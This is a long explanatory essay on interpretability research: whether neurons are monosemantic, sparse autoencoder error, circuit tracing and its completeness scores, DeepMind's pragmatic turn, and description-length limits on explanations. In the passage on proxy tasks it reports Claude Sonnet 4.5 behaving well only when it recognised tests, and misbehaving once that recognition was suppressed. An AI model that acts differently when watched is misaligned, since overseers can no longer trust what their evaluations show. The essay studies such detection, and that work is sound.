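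Counting poles gives a higher share with a single meaning than counting neurons does. A neuron that responds to rain at one pole and to tax law at the other has two meanings, but each of its poles has one. If 90 per cent of poles have one main meaning, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main meaning in 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and even in those neurons the two meanings may differ.

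The model and the standard have changed since 2023 as well. Mowshowitz points out that interpretability did not jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent on a like-for-like basis. The closest comparison is a re-audit of GPT-2 XL that Hindustan Times reports:

| Audit | Model | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that were interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
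| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The weights of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. The figures do not show how much each contributed. A neuron with a recognisable main meaning can still fail the 2023 project's simulation test if its description is poor or if it also responds weakly to other things. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70 per cent is only about four points either way, so the main uncertainty is in judging what counts as one meaning.

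Cammarata says much of this himself in a note to the 90 per cent figure, which he explains changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to people associated with him and to his supporters' red hats, so an auditor who looks at weak activations will count more related meanings. Cammarata included the number because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise. In small samples that he has examined more closely, and for strong activations only, he estimates that nearer 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

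The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives the company's February 2026 valuation as $1.25 billion. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. These are reasons to want tests by people outside the company, though they don't make the claims false.

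### Three tests of the neurons

In November, Goodfire published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who include Cammarata, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate banks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers tested three ways neurons could be bad units of study. Single neurons might have no identifiable role of their own, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or their activations might not be predictable from a description.

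Tigges and colleagues first measured how many activations matter. On each run of the model, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9 per cent rise would take it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

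So most neurons contribute little on any one run. The model may still need them, because different neurons are weak on different texts. The result also does not show whether the strong activations have a clear meaning. An average can hide rare failures. If the removal destroyed an ability that the model needs on one token in 10,000, and the loss on each of those tokens rose by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005.

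To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", so a neuron that takes part in two kinds of circuit has two modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method depends less on a person's sense of which texts are alike, because it groups uses of a neuron by what happens in the model. Researchers still have to choose how different two sets of connections must be to count as two modes.

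For the last question, AI agents experimented on neurons and described them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is an easy comparison, because random passages rarely cover closely related topics, such as Utah for a neuron described as "Colorado". The score is also a poor guide to false alarms on ordinary text, which are a problem for any neuron that is rarely active.

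The simulation test is stricter because it measures the effect on the model. The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, then put back activations that a simulator had predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. If the best possible restoration could undo 80 per cent of the total damage, for example, the simulator would have undone only 58 per cent of the total. The figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, so the strong activations are the right ones to test first. But the test covers one neuron at a time, so it does not measure how errors would build up if a simulator replaced thousands of neurons together.

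In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it may leave out other things that also do. For example, pictures of cats might strongly activate neuron 4e:55 without showing that it also responds to cars.

Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and argue that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover. Their evidence supports this argument for strong activations in the model they studied.

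### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who was first author of the 2023 study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay interesting but objects that its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the big picture.

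Whether the "iy" neuron counts for or against the 90 per cent depends on how "one meaning" is defined. If a short label must cover every trigger, the neuron fails, since "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious label in common. If it is enough that one trigger grew out of the other, the neuron passes. Under the test that Tigges and colleagues use, the answer depends on whether the model processes the two triggers through the same connections.

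A loose standard is also risky because an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any set of things. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, defends Cammarata with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. Ball is right that a model may sort the world differently from a person. But Italy also produces wine, shoes and pasta, and if the neuron did not respond to these, "made in Italy" would be a coincidence that the observer had mistaken for a meaning. A label is worth accepting only if it predicts new cases, as "V shape" did for the dobermann.

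Cammarata has partly moved away from counting meanings. Ball quotes him calling the question of whether neurons have one meaning "almost the wrong question"; he prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. If he is right, Nanda's objection is less serious for the research programme, since a description can be useful without reducing a neuron to one concept, but more serious for the 90 per cent figure, which depends on counting meanings.

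### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually judge a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the vector of the current token. The activation changes the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but not the direction. For example, a neuron with the output vector (1, 0, 2) adds (3, 0, 6) when its activation is 3 and (−1, 0, −2) when its activation is −1.

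In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron is active both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

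Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not confirm the separate claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. A neuron that responds to many unrelated texts can still pass their test if it adds the same thing each time. The finding helps explain how the model arrived at a word, but predicting when a neuron will become active also requires a description of its inputs.

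Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that layers may represent the same concept differently, so that understanding one layer doesn't help with the next. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore still follow a fact that is spread over many neurons, but has to read many of them to do so.

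In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put single neurons to practical use. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but simpler classifiers trained on labelled examples again usually did better. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model by further training. Neurons can therefore be useful without extra training or labels, which is an advantage over an autoencoder.

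These results come from outside Goodfire and from a different model, so they are the best independent support so far for studying neurons directly. But they are early, and they do not test Cammarata's percentages.

### Where superposition may occur

Even if most neurons have recognisable roles, superposition may occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream (the vector passed from layer to layer for each token) but not in the neurons.

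This kind of compression relies on directions that are almost at right angles. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can point in at most 1,000 directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another, but in many more that are nearly so. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another. If two features overlap by 0.1, one that is present at a strength of 1 adds a false signal of 0.1 to the measurement of the other. If 100 other features are present at that strength, and their false signals are randomly positive or negative, the total is typically 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is as large as the real signal.

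Linsefors gives four reasons for her view:

- Superposition everywhere in the network would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In GPT-2 XL, for instance, it has 1,600 numbers per token, while the network has 307,200 neurons.
- The network could correct the errors that interference causes, but this is probably not worth the cost.
- A method that splits a network's weights into components found fewer active components in the layers of neurons than there were neurons, so the network had no obvious need to make neurons share.

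Her claim is limited to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything. It is an expectation based on theory and on small artificial models. The method behind her fourth reason comes from Goodfire. If she is right, both sides of the older debate were partly correct. Researchers could read the neurons directly, but might still need a learned dictionary to read the vector that passes between the layers.

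### Neurons in combination

Neurons can have recognisable meanings without being the best units for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them more interpretable. This may not hold for current models, because AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata blames the disorder of such early models on their design. But according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

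The choice of texts matters for combinations as much as for single neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire publications, praises the work but points out that the original reason for studying the inside of a model was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. The roles that researchers identify using ordinary text may not be the ones that matter in those situations. The reply also notes that no one outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

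Nanda's other worry is that people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they understand all of it. In his example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but someone who read them would not know about the plan.

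## How much of a model's computation explanations leave out

Nanda's sock neuron example is about completeness, the share of the subject model's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Adding more labels of the same kind would not reveal the plan either.

The same gap appears in a real model when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin" are all active when it answers, but these labels don't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital, or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the connections between the features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found that the model does both at once. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California"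 features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Explanations also leave out parts of a model's computation because the researcher's dictionary has no entry for something the model represents, or because the researcher cuts detail to keep the explanation readable. Researchers can measure both losses, at least roughly.

### What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

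Researchers measure how much a sparse autoencoder's error matters by replacing a layer's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, running the later layers, and seeing how far the loss rises. Suppose the loss is 2 with the original activations, 2.2 with the reconstructions, and 7 with the layer set to zero. The autoencoder has then recovered (7 − 2.2)/(7 − 2), or 96 per cent, of the loss. This percentage is high mainly because the comparison is with a model that has lost a whole layer and performs very badly. Using the reconstructions in just this one layer still lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 11.1 per cent.

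Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but only up to a point. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, start from an earlier finding that the error follows a power law with a constant added to it. For a dictionary with *n* entries,

error = *c* + *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

In a made-up example, *c* is 0.15, and the other term is 0.16 at 10,000 entries and halves with every tenfold increase in entries. The error is then 0.31 with 10,000 entries, 0.23 with 100,000 and 0.19 with a million, and it never falls below 0.15, however large the dictionary.

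Engels and colleagues examined the error left by published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear formula applied to the original activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size from token to token. It also predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder, so the error is not just random noise. Large autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

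They then split the error into a part that the formula predicts and a part that it doesn't. The predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably contains features that the autoencoder has not yet learned, like "fog" in the toy example. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size while the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active entries per token was fixed. A new autoencoder trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and found less interpretable features. Yet the model uses it, since each part of the error raised the loss in proportion to its size.

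Nobody has established what the unpredictable part is. A model may not represent everything as a sum of separate directions. Engels and colleagues mention circular representations in two language models, like the circle in the modular-addition network, and a dictionary of single directions may describe a circle badly. Some of the unpredictable part may also come from the method. A better procedure for choosing the strengths hardly reduced it, but information from autoencoders on earlier layers reduced it more. The claim that the unpredictable part will stay constant in still larger dictionaries is extrapolated from models that were small by 2024 standards.

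### Circuit tracing step by step

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the model computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing to try to show that computation (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the model's banks of neurons from their inputs. Each of its features takes the token's vector at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers then build a replacement model that uses these features instead of the neurons and keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement built with a 10-million-feature transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original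 model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor guide to how the original produced a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which contain the difference between the neurons' real output and the reconstruction. The patched replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that the outputs match only because the error nodes supply whatever the features fail to capture.

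Next comes the attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on this one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight:

*A* = *a* × *w*

Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and connects to "say Austin" with a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. "Say a capital" has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2, and an error node contributes 1. "Say Austin" then receives 6 in total, one sixth of it unexplained. An error node has no inputs of its own, so a researcher tracing the answer backwards has to stop there.

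Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune the nodes and connections that influence the answer least. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features that respond to the word "digital". To check whether the graph predicts what happens in the original model, they suppress or amplify these groups there, as in the swap of Texas for California.

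Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies them to conversations of up to six turns, defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node.

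A high replacement score is harder to achieve than a high completeness score. For example, a chain might run from the token "Dallas" to a "Dallas" feature, then to "Texas", then to the answer "Austin". If every node after the token gets 80 per cent of its input from the previous one and 20 per cent from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt. For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement, probably because it produces longer chains.

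Pruning lowers the scores further, since whatever the researchers remove counts as unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, they report:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can probably follow 27 nodes, but at that size 42 per cent of the influence is missing.

### What the graphs miss

The completeness score covers only the kinds of computation that the graph represents. The graph takes attention patterns as given. When the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the more important fact that the model looked back at that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude chose the option for 1945, but the graph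 did not show how it recognised the right answer. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to trace attention as well.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain what the model did. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people, but features for a familiar name suppress its "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

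When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder was trained on ordinary text.

The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model by different steps. To test this, the researchers altered features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

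### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in those cases, the mechanisms they described were a small fraction of what the model was doing. The estimate is informal, since the researchers themselves judged what was satisfying, but they had little reason to understate their success.

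Understanding a circuit is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a figure of about two hours for an experienced tracer. A graph explains a single output token, so at that rate a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

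Several groups have since automated the slowest steps. Probe prompting runs the model on many varied prompts about a concept and groups the features that respond similarly. Across five prompts, its simplified graphs had an average completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54. Birardi and Paulo write in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that such tools are still necessary because the circuits contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts.

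In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to group features using their descriptions. On questions about capitals, the model found the group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 prompts. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, from which a second model picked out the interesting ones for people to read. The 97 per cent is not an improvement on Anthropic's success rate of a quarter, because circuit tracing already worked on questions about capitals. Automation saves people time on grouping, but it does not explain the computation that the error nodes represent.

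*ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process, from tracing to written descriptions, and uses neurons instead of transcoder features. This avoids error nodes because the original model does all the computing. But the method keeps only neurons whose influence exceeds a threshold and leaves the rest unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still warns that traced circuits may cover only part of the mechanism and that people must condense the graphs to understand them.

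### More neurons per token in larger models

Researchers can also use neurons to study how the task grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues had found that one model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent when they kept a small share of its expert neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) took that 2.9 per cent as a fixed limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, need to stay within it.

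In all four families of ordinary models, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
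| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If every neuron had a perfect label and a person read one label every ten seconds, reading the labels for one token would take about one working week for the 14,000 neurons and about 20 working weeks for the 286,000.

The study is a little-known group's first post on the forum LessWrong, so its figures need an independent check. A fixed percentage rise in loss is also a stricter limit for a larger model, because its loss is lower to begin with. A 2.9 per cent rise is 0.087 at a loss of 3 but 0.058 at a loss of 2, which may explain part of the increase in neurons. The number of neurons also doesn't settle how hard a model is to understand, since many neurons may have similar functions and a person could treat them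 as a group. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether labels fit the neurons but plans to do so next.

The group also questions how far the original result applies. Tigges and colleagues did not count one bank of neurons that is active on every token. With that bank included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the same model's active neurons, compared with the 7.8 per cent they reported for the experts alone. Ranking all the model's neurons together lowers the share it needs to 12 per cent.

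### When every description has to be right

An explanation with many parts can fail even if each part is reliable. Take a circuit with 20 features whose descriptions are each 97 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or little better than a coin toss. For the graph with 55 nodes, it is about 19 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all 20 descriptions, a researcher would need each one to be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

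Real errors are not independent. If a single flaw in the explainer model causes them all, they tend to occur together, and the chance that every description is right could be much higher than 54 per cent. Some errors also matter little, such as labelling a feature "Texas" when it responds to "Texas and Oklahoma". Researchers can also test a whole chain at once, and the change of answer to "Sacramento" supported several labels together. But such a test covers only the prompts researchers try.

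Two-digit addition gave Ameisen and colleagues a rare chance to check their feature labels, because they could run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 as representing sums ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for features that deal with vaguer subjects, such as the dozens involved in refusing a request.

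### Showing that something is absent

How complete an explanation must be depends on what people want to claim. A researcher can show that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users by finding one and confirming that it works as described, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. Showing that the model has no such mechanism requires accounting for every place where one could be.

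Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden fault, and an inspection never raises a false alarm. A positive result then proves the fault is there, however little of the model the inspection covers, but how much a clean result lowers the probability of a fault depends on coverage. If the inspection catches 80 per cent of such faults, a clean result lowers the probability from 10 per cent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2.2 per cent. If the inspection catches only 25 per cent, the probability falls only to 7.7 per cent.

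The completeness score is an average over ordinary text, and the unexplained part is not a random sample of what the model does. On the scrambled request for malware, which was an unusual input, the error nodes obscured nearly everything. A fault that appears only in strange situations is likely to be in the part that researchers explain worst, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that an inspection catches 80 per cent of faults.

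Hindustan Times reported Nanda's worry about combinations of harmless neurons, and checking those combinations would make the task larger still. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons. Researchers can ignore pairs that are never active together, but they know which pairs those are only for the texts they have tried.

Amodei wants something more modest than proof of absence, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. In 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Developers can estimate how many faults such a scan catches by planting some. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. This is a sensible way to measure the scan, although faults that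 arise on their own in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

### DeepMind's narrower questions

In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It lists several obstacles: the error of sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away", features can be spread across layers, and models compensate when researchers disable a part. Models now also work through long conversations and use other software, so there is much more behaviour to explain than a single prediction.

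The team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders, judging progress largely by how small an error they left at a given sparsity. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would allow people to do. The researchers learned more from trying actual tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. Autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

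The team now starts from a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for a problem people expect with future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

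The researchers understood very little of Sonnet 4.5 and still showed something important, that it behaved badly. But if the rate of bad behaviour had stayed at zero, they could not have told whether the model was well behaved or the subtraction had failed to hide the test from it.

Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda said in the interview that he wants a portfolio of methods, including simple classifiers trained on activations, that each add some confidence that a system is safe. In its milder announcement, the team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask others to stop pursuing it.

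One reader responded to the announcement by arguing that this way of choosing projects steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about science in general, but it would still be unclear whether there is a theory of trained networks to discover.

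### The case for the full map

Those who still want a complete account argue that researchers have barely started and have unusually good conditions for the work. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time at the time. It points out that these researchers can see every weight and activation and run as many experiments as their computers allow, whereas biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements of living things. Methods such as dictionary learning also need no human labels, so they can scale with the models, and AI agents can do the tedious work of sorting the results.

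Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip and still didn't work out how it worked, so complete access can't be enough for understanding. But their methods were crude compared with circuit tracing, which does produce explanations that hold up in experiments on the original model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, though he worried that powerful AI might arrive sooner. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain.

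The unpredictable error that Engels and colleagues found gives optimists a specific target. If Goodfire's method of splitting up a network's weights leaves a remainder that keeps shrinking as researchers use more computation, then the constant in the power law was a flaw of autoencoders rather than a property of the models. DeepMind's team thinks ambitious methods should also have to perform well on tasks, so it would want more evidence than that.

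## Whether a short explanation exists and can be found

A complete explanation of a model helps people only if it is much shorter than the list of weights and someone can find it. A short explanation may exist that no practical search would find, and even a perfect search would fail if every accurate explanation were about as long as the weights.

### How many models would fit in a book

The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description because a program can print "0" a million times, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program can begin with a translator from another language, which adds only a fixed number of bits.

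Most objects have no short description, because there are fewer short descriptions than objects. Three binary digits (bits) have eight settings, from 000 to 111, but only three descriptions are at most one bit long (0, 1 and the empty description), so at most three of the eight settings can have a description that short. In general, there are 2^(*k*+1) − 1 descriptions of at most *k* bits, and each can describe only one setting.

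A 100,000-word book holds about 4.8 million bits, at six characters a word (including the space) and eight bits a character. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, as much as about 26,667 such books. Fewer than one in 10^(38.5 billion) of the possible settings of those weights can be described exactly in one book or less. Even if longer descriptions are allowed, fewer than one setting in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the setting itself.

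The proof has no gaps, but it concerns all possible weight settings, and training does not pick one at random.

### Why trained networks are not typical

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's training data comes from a world with regularities, and that a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has learned some of them. In their example, anyone who has the equation and starting position of an ideal pendulum can work out every later position without storing any of them. A network trained on randomly scrambled data may memorise it, but has no regularities to generalise from. A model that does well on new inputs must therefore have some structure that a shorter description could use. It is unclear how much of this structure there is, since a language model also has to store many separate facts.

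Many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. The 512 neurons of the modular-addition network have about 2^3,875 possible orders, so an explanation that ignores the order saves about 3,875 bits. That is only about 0.1 per cent of the 3.6 million bits in its weights (at 16 bits each). Larger savings have to come from weights whose exact values don't matter. That network must have had many such weights, because Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its neurons with simple formulas and it stayed just as accurate.

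The modular-addition network has a very short exact description. A program of a few thousand characters can list the sums, set the random starting weights and run the training, and it will reproduce every weight if the run is repeatable. But the program only describes the training and doesn't explain how the network adds. For a large language model, such a program would usually be longer than the weights, because it would have to contain the training text.

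### The trade-off between length and error

An explanation does not have to be exact. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and asks how small the error can be if the explanation has at most *k* bits. For a model *f*, this smallest error is

ε(*k*) = the minimum of error(*f*, *g*) over all functions *g* with a description of at most *k* bits

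The error never rises as *k* grows, because a longer limit still allows every shorter explanation. It reaches zero when *k* equals the description length of *f*.

A hypothetical network adds correctly on a 113-hour clock except for 100 of the 12,769 sums, where it gives arbitrary wrong answers. Listing one exception takes about 20 bits, with about 13.6 to identify the sum and 6.8 to give the network's answer.

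| Explanation | Extra bits | Sums it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It adds" | 0 | 0.8% |
| "It adds", plus 50 exceptions | About 1,000 | 0.4% |
| "It adds", plus all 100 exceptions | About 2,000 | None |

If a network's answers to all 12,769 sums were chosen at random, the full list of answers takes about 87,000 bits, and someone who stores half of it will still be wrong about nearly half the sums. A model with no short exact explanation can still have an excellent short approximation, but only if most of its behaviour follows a rule.

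Rao's central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. The theorem measures the model's complexity by the shortest program that computes the same function, which may be far shorter than the weights. The result is true almost by definition, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would itself be such a program and so could not be shorter than the shortest one. A single mismatch may be harmless. Rao distinguishes average error, which one mistake in 12,769 sums would barely change, from worst-case error, which matters if someone might deliberately look for the sum the explanation gets wrong.

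Some of the paper's stronger claims do not hold up. Rao states that for a random yes-or-no function, nearly every explanation shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that stores the answers for 60 per cent of inputs and gives "no" for the rest would be 40 per cent shorter than the table and wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs.

Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao divides each input's range into intervals and records one value for every combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 values and ten inputs need 10 billion. This only shows how long one crude kind of explanation is. The sum of ten inputs, for example, is a smooth function that takes one line to describe. Rao's matching lower limit, when solved for length, grows only in proportion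 to the number of inputs.

Rao's paper concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error together. This follows if people can interpret only explanations below a fixed length and developers may build models of any complexity. The result does not establish whether any existing model is too complex for such an explanation. Researchers cannot settle this by computing the model's description length, because no general method for doing so exists. Failing to find a short explanation therefore does not prove that there is none. Rao adds that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs, which gives some support for studying one behaviour at a time.

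### The cost of finding a circuit

A network can have a short description that nobody can find. Suppose someone fills a network's weights with the output of an encryption program that starts from a 256-bit key. The program and the key together are a short, exact description of the weights, but if the encryption is good, nobody who has only the weights will find the key.

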